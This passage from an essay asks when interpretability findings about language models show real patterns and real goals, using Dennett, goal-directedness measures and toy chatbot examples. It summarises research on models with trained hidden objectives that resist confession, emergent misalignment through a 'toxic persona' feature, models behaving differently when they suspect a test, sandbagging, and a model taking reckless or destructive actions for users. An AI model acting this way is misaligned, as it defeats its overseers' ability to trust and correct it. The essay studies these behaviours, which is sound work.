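In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) offers a position between the two. He presents six pictures, each made by a program that prints ten rows of 90 dots. Every row alternates between ten black dots and ten white ones, so the picture shows five black squares separated by white ones. The program then reverses some of the dots at random. The squares are obvious when it reverses few dots, but they disappear when it reverses each dot with a probability of 50%.

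We can send someone the picture dot by dot, which takes 900 bits. Or we can say "alternating bars of ten" and list the exceptions. The table gives the approximate number of bits for the exceptions, using the most efficient code, and how often someone who knows about the bars would guess a hidden dot correctly:

| Dots reversed | Bits for the exceptions | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 99% |
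| 10% | 422 | 90% |
| 25% | 730 | 75% |
| 33% | 823 | 67% |
| 50% | 900 | 50% |

For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list of dots, even if nobody ever thinks of that description. The bars are real at 25% noise, although a quarter of the dots don't fit them. At 33%, they save only 77 bits, before subtracting the bits needed to describe the bars. Whether a pattern exists is therefore a fact about the data, but we choose how much noise to tolerate. Dennett imagines two people who see different patterns in the same data and bet on what comes next. If both make money, he sees no reason to insist that only one of the patterns is real.

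This view suits feature descriptions quite well. A small dictionary and a large one can both capture real patterns in a model's activations, though the small one leaves more noise. The view also explains why so many directions in activation space are of no interest. Most are probably like Dennett's "lost sock center", which he defines as the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost. That point has a definite location, but unlike a centre of gravity, it doesn't help anyone predict anything.

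Critics object that there are infinitely many ways to divide the same data into pattern and noise, so compression alone would make far too many patterns real. James Ladyman and Don Ross set a stricter standard in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007). They require a pattern to be projectible, meaning that information about one part of it lets us infer something about unobserved parts. They also require that no more economical pattern supply the same information, so that the pattern isn't redundant. Martínez and a co-author derive a simpler criterion from conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that can reproduce the data given other information. This is a natural way to measure redundancy because it shows how much a new pattern shortens the program once we know the others.

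The ban on redundancy helps with two earlier puzzles. A feature for blue squares is redundant if we already have features for "blue" and "square", unless later layers treat the combination differently. The parasite feature in the gender example is redundant too, because the second neuron alone predicts the verb. Applying the standard to a whole language model would be much harder, because nobody can check every rival pattern.

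### A case unlike the tests

Suppose a monitor labelled "deception" has caught all 300 lies in a test made up of quizzes and role-plays. A company wants to use it on an AI agent that runs experiments and might leave a failed one out of its report.

An instrumentalist can infer from the test, with 95% confidence, that the monitor will miss fewer than about 1% of future lies if they come from the same sources as the 300. The instrumentalist can also look at how similar tools have done. The probe that Yoo and Skapars trained on role-plays was poor at detecting sandbagging, which is a reason to expect trouble with this monitor too. The best option is to test the monitor on some reports with deliberate omissions.

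The instrumentalist can't infer from the label that the monitor will catch omissions, and the 1% figure doesn't cover omissions either. If the monitor flags nothing, that is little evidence that the agent reported everything. Nothing in the test suggests that suppressing the feature would make the agent more honest. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this kind of trust to trust in an oracle, which gives no reasons, so we can judge it only by its past record.

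With the right evidence, a realist could expect the monitor to work in new kinds of cases. Suppose researchers had shown that the model uses this feature when it misleads people in sales talk, games and exams, even when all its statements are true, and that suppressing the feature makes it mislead people less often. They would then have reason to expect the monitor to catch a misleading omission in a lab report before anyone had an example to test. Without such evidence, calling the feature real gives no reason to trust the monitor beyond its 300 successes, and the realist should be as cautious as the instrumentalist.

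## When a feature description supports a claim about goals

If suppressing a feature makes a model mislead people less often in sales talk, games and exams, then the feature affects how often the model misleads people. It is a stronger claim that the model has the goal of misleading them. If a system has a goal, we should expect it to keep bringing about the same outcome when its usual means stop working or its circumstances change.

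Suppose a shop's chatbot often recommends Acme laptops. It could represent Acme as a topic without favouring it, as when summarising a news story about the company. It could have a trait, such as enthusiasm, that affects everything it writes. It could have a habit of naming Acme first whenever someone asks about laptops. Or it could have the goal of selling Acme laptops. If the shop forbids it to name brands, a chatbot with only the habit will give neutral advice, but one with the goal might tell customers to insist on a type of hinge that only Acme makes.

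A claim that a system has a goal should specify which obstacles the system can get around, because few systems can get around all of them. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 °C when someone opens a window, but if someone unplugs the heater, it has no other way to warm the room. Failure doesn't prove that the goal is absent, because the system may be unable to reach it.

### Beliefs, desires and features

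We take what Dennett calls the intentional stance when we predict what something will do by assuming that it has certain beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. Someone playing against a chess computer can't work through its program, but can often predict its next move by assuming that it wants to win. For Dennett, if this strategy predicts a system's behaviour reliably, the system really does have beliefs and desires. The pattern in its behaviour is real in the same way as the pattern in his noisy bars.

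This view doesn't require the system to contain a representation of the goal. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) contrasts it with representationalism, which also requires an internal representation that plays the right part in producing the behaviour. A representationalist therefore has more reason to look for goals among a model's features.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) explains why a list of active features isn't enough to show what a model believes or has as a goal. If a model's features for "kill" and "humans" are both active, it may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a feature for a whole proposition, such as "there is a war", doesn't show whether the model believes that there is a war or has war as a goal. Philosophers call beliefs and desires propositional attitudes, and Chalmers calls the project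 of finding them in AI systems propositional interpretability. He would like a "thought log" that lists a system's attitudes as they occur. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, 80% confidence that a certain queen move would win, and then the goal of making that move.

Current tools are far from supporting claims about a model's goals. Chalmers points out that the sycophancy feature in Claude 3 Sonnet may mark a trait, since a model can flatter people without having a concept of flattery. Researchers can train a probe for something like a belief because they can label the examples, for instance by checking whether a square on the Othello board holds a black piece. But they usually have no independent labels for a model's goals.

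Researchers can look at how the model uses a representation. Roughly, a system desires an outcome if its actions would bring that outcome about in a world where its beliefs were true. If we change one of those beliefs and leave the desire alone, the system's actions should change predictably.

### Putting a number on it

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a formula. They ask how well we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a given outcome, compared with guessing at random. For a single decision, their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is

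MEG = max over β of the average of [ln p_β(action | situation) − ln(1/n)]

Here n is the number of available actions, and p_β is the behaviour of an imaginary agent that pursues the outcome but is otherwise as random as possible. The parameter β sets how strongly this agent favours actions that lead to the outcome. The average is over the real system's actions, and if the system makes several decisions, their terms are summed.

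In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which contains cheese, and goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The imaginary agent that best predicts the mouse also goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The average of ln p is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50, while random guessing gives ln ½, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum, and one that moves at random scores 0. The score also falls if the outcome is easy to reach by accident. When the researchers enlarged the target area in a simulated grid, even perfect performance counted as weaker evidence of aiming at it.

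Now suppose a lamp always hangs over the cheese. One mouse follows the smell and another follows the lamp, so both always reach the cheese and score 0.69. If we hang the lamp on a random side, the second mouse reaches the cheese only half the time and its score drops to zero. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends on the situations where we apply it, and suggest that interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones.

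The measure also depends on which outcomes we consider. Any fully predictable system gets the maximum score for the "goal" of performing exactly the actions it performs, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would tell us little. If a system can affect an outcome only through some intermediate step, it provably scores at least as high for the step as for the outcome. So if the chatbot can sell laptops only by getting customers to the checkout page, we can't conclude from its score that its goal is the sale and not just getting customers to that page.

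### Two chatbots that sell the same laptops

Imagine two chatbots that favour Acme laptops equally in every test. The first predicts which brand the customer will buy after each possible reply, and chooses the reply most likely to sell an Acme laptop. It has an internal variable for the brand it is trying to sell. The second has 20 separate habits, such as naming Acme first, mentioning its discounts and dwelling on other brands' faults.

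We could tell both chatbots that customers in this shop distrust the first brand named and usually buy the second. The first chatbot should then start naming Acme second, while the second should keep naming it first. The information has to be something their training is unlikely to have covered, or the second chatbot might have a habit for this situation too.

We could also intervene inside the network by replacing Acme with another brand, Birch. This should make everything the first chatbot does favour Birch. But it could have the same effect on the second if all 20 habits read the brand from one shared feature. A single intervention that changes many behaviours may therefore have found only a topic that many habits use. To tell the two apart, we have to change the brand and the customers' preference together:

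| Change | Chatbot with a goal | Chatbot with habits that share a brand feature |
|---|---|---|
| None | Acme first | Acme first |
| Customers buy the second brand named | Acme second | Acme first |
| Brand feature set to Birch | Birch first | Birch first |
| Both | Birch second | Birch first |

If the first chatbot failed this test, it might only have misunderstood the remark about customers. We could check by asking it what a salesperson for Acme should do in this shop. If it passed the test, we could hold the brand variable fixed and resample the rest of its activations from other conversations. Its sales tactics might change, but the brand it favours should not. If the brand did change, the variable wouldn't screen off the rest of the network, and something else would be helping to set the goal.

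### A key without a door

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B's behaviour and examined its internals. They had the model move through a grid towards a target square. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and reached the target in all 100 runs. Rotating or reflecting the grid did not significantly change its performance. Both results are consistent with the model having the goal of reaching the target.

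Arghal and colleagues then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. They suspect an association from training, since keys usually mean progress in games. The model could have a habit of moving towards keys or a competing goal of having one. Putting the key behind a wall would help distinguish the two, because a model with the goal should go round the wall to get it.

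Arghal and colleagues trained probes on the model's activations to reconstruct its map of the grid. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were the best available according to the reconstructed map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, about 58% would have been correct on that map, so the model may have been pursuing the target with an inaccurate map. But there are only four directions to move in, so some of these matches would be chance, and the moves fit the real grid slightly better (about 87%) than the reconstructed one. Replacing activations at a single layer where the probes could read the map didn't change the model's moves; the researchers had to replace them at every layer at once. The probes therefore read information about the goal's location, but nobody has yet shown that the model uses it in the form they read.

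### Auditing a model for a hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have the hidden objective of pleasing reward models, the automatic graders that score answers during training. They first trained the model on documents describing about 50 invented flaws in these graders, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of the flaws, and it also exploited others that it had only read about. This is good evidence for a goal, because a habit of adding chocolate to recipes doesn't explain why the model would exploit a flaw it hadn't been trained to exploit.

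Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the objective was. Three teams had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and it failed. It probably failed because it had less access, though four teams are too few to rule out differences in skill. A team could name the objective after reading about it in the training documents, without finding anything in the network that represents it.

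A larger successor, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, used 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours between them, and trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator built on Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced the human teams. It could make ten guesses about each model, and an investigation succeeded if any of them was right:

| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
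| Chat, plus a second model that writes many passages for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit. Tools that use a model's activations helped somewhat when the model had learned its behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker kind of training against confession, raising average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made hardly any difference when the model had learned from example conversations. This may be because learning from descriptions creates a representation of the behaviour itself, which is easier to find than a change in how the model responds.

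Correctly guessing a model's behaviour in this benchmark doesn't show that the model has a goal. Flattery, one of the 14 behaviours, could be a trait or a collection of habits. Secret loyalty to a country is a better candidate for a goal, but to confirm it we would have to change which actions serve that country and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match.

### Personas

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes, and it became malicious in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect by training it on bad advice about health, law and other subjects (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested bank robbery to someone who needed money quickly.

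To find the cause of the misalignment, the researchers compared how strongly 2.1 million autoencoder features activated on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning. They steered the original model with each of the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest of these is most active on speech by morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them. The feature also became more active in models fine-tuned on data that was only 5% bad, although those models still passed the misalignment tests.

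The toxic persona feature changes what the model advises people to do, not just its tone. But steering with it produced more illegal recommendations without more factual errors, whereas steering with a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. No single feature reproduced the mix of misbehaviour seen in any of the fine-tuned models, so something besides the toxic persona feature also affects how these models misbehave. The 44 questions mostly ask for advice or opinions, so answers to them can't show whether the model would keep working towards a harmful outcome after its first attempt failed.

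*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) extends the method to open models. Only 20% of the candidate features caused misalignment when steered, and how much a feature rose during fine-tuning didn't predict the strength of its effect. Steering a "harmful jailbreak persona" feature in Gemma 3 27B raised the misalignment rate to 62%, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. The three strongest features in Gemma 2 each caused a different form of misalignment, which suggests that they represent several characters or traits rather than one malicious goal.

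Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, took more care to separate a persona from a style of writing. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct processed the same answer twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answer was the same, any difference in its activations came from the description of the speaker. Across four unrelated topics, these differences shared a small set of directions, and about 82% of this set lay outside a similar set for style.

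Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding them to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. This is strong evidence that the directions matter, though only for one model. But removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour the fine-tuning was supposed to teach. The model may therefore need them to give bad advice of any kind, whether or not it has some broader aim.

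Persona vectors, which are directions associated with a character trait, seem to form early in training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports finding them within the first 0.22% of OLMo-3's pretraining, and these early vectors could still steer the finished chat model. A persona can therefore outlast large changes to the weights. We might expect that of a goal, but a stable trait would also persist.

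### Generous words and generous choices

Experiments with games can separate a model's statements from its behavior. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, built a steering vector for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B from its answers to moral dilemmas. They gave the model $100 and asked how much it would give another player. It gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with it.

Steering towards forgiveness, by contrast, made the model sound more forgiving but entrust the other player with less money in a game where that player had previously betrayed its trust. The model talked about "rebuilding confidence" through small, careful steps, such as sending $30. An evaluation that scored only the language would have found more forgiveness, although the model's choices had moved in the opposite direction.

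Even the $55 doesn't show that the model has a goal of helping the other player. In all the games for which Sun and Zhang report the amounts offered, giving more money is generous. We could change the rules so that every dollar the model gives away costs the other player two dollars. A model that aimed to help should then give nothing, while one with a habit of giving money away would keep giving.

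Sun and Zhang also made a vector for expecting altruism from others. It had a larger effect than the first vector on the model's predictions of what the other player would give. The model thus seems to represent altruism in partly different ways depending on whether it concerns the model's own conduct or its expectations of someone else. Chalmers's distinction between attitudes requires differences of this kind, and a single feature labelled "altruism" could hide them.

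### Changing whether a model expects a test

The steering in Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which raised the rate of misbehaviour from 0% to about 8%, changed something closer to a belief than to a goal. *Tim Hua's Shortform* adds that the model had become increasingly aware of evaluations during the later stages of training, and that features related to evaluations had become active more often. If the model behaves well because it thinks it is being tested, it may have the goal of passing tests, or it may have a habit of being cautious whenever a prompt looks like a test. We could distinguish the two by telling the model that the test penalises excessive caution. A model that wanted to pass should then become less cautious, while a model with only the habit would stay as cautious as before.

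Counting how often a model mentions being tested is not enough alone to measure what it expects. *Evaluation Awareness* summarises an automated audit in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview commented on being evaluated about 30% more often than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributes the increase more to changes in the frequency and wording of refusals, which became more common, than to a large change in how the model reasons about being tested.

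Steering may also leave a model partly expecting that it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to produce a particular marker when tested. Telling the model in the prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation nearly eliminated the marker on every dataset. Steering vectors were less effective than such prompts. If a vector has little effect on a model's behaviour, we therefore have to check whether it changed what the model expects before concluding anything about the model's goals.

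Representing wrongdoing is also different from having it as a goal. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to accomplish what a user wants, and that its activations indicate awareness that these actions are transgressive. On this account, the model represents the transgression but aims at the user's task. We could test this by offering the model an equally effective way to complete the task without breaking any rules. If the transgression is only a means, the model should be willing to use this alternative.

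### Whether goals are only in the interpretation

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) denies that goal-directedness is an objective property and argues that measuring it shows only how well a system fits the framework we have chosen. One of the paper's arguments concerns how finely we describe a goal. A mouse heading for cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just not to be hungry. We could replace the cheese with cream cheese or bread to rule out some of these descriptions, but we would never rule out every alternative.

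Experiments can't settle exactly what a system's goal is, but other explanations have the same problem. Woodward's pigeon pecks at red targets, and we can't determine from any finite set of experiments exactly which shades it would peck at. We can still know that the target's colour makes a difference and its shape doesn't. Similarly, we can establish that a chatbot is trying to sell Acme laptops without settling whether it would also try to sell a tablet that Acme released next year.

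A second argument is based on multiple realizability, meaning that even one system can pursue the same goal through several mechanisms. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, and they conclude that networks don't encode goals directly. But the tasks were to sort points into two groups, which hardly involves pursuing an outcome. Goals would also be hard to detect in raw weights, because the order of the hidden neurons is arbitrary. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether activations in a language model can represent a goal. Multiple realizability does mean, though, that a goal feature found in one model may be missing from another that pursues the same goal.

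Goals may also depend on things outside the system. A mouse may find cheese by searching for something yellow, without representing cheese. Chalmers replies that we can include the environment in the interpretation, or describe the goal in terms of what the system represents. Describing the mouse's goal as finding something yellow predicts more, since it implies that the mouse would also go after a yellow sponge.

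Rajcic and Søgaard's most general argument comes from Dennett. They argue that several interpretations of a system can be equally valid if each predicts its behaviour in some context, so there is no further fact about which goal the system has. This is plausible for interpretations that agree about everything the system would do. But the two chatbots behave the same way only on the tests. When we change which brand customers buy, the chatbots behave differently, and the difference doesn't depend on who is interpreting them. An interpretationist can accept this by counting the new responses as more behaviour to predict. A representationalist can add that finding the variable inside the first chatbot would have let us predict the difference before we changed anything.

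Rajcic and Søgaard recommend observing AI agents in realistic simulations instead of searching for goals. This would catch many problems, and Williams and colleagues likewise argue that studying behaviour in unusual cases should guide the search for mechanisms. But a model that behaves better when it recognises a test might also recognise a simulation, so observation alone can miss goals it pursues only outside simulations.

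The sceptics could still object that a language model behaves too differently across conversations to have goals at all, since it can play a helpful assistant in one and a villain in another. Beckmann and Butlin suggest three candidates for what might have beliefs and desires: the model running in a single conversation, a persona within that conversation, or a persona that recurs across conversations. If the goal belongs to a persona, we should expect the model to pursue it only while that persona is active. Evidence from one conversation would then apply to another only if we could show that the same persona was present in both.
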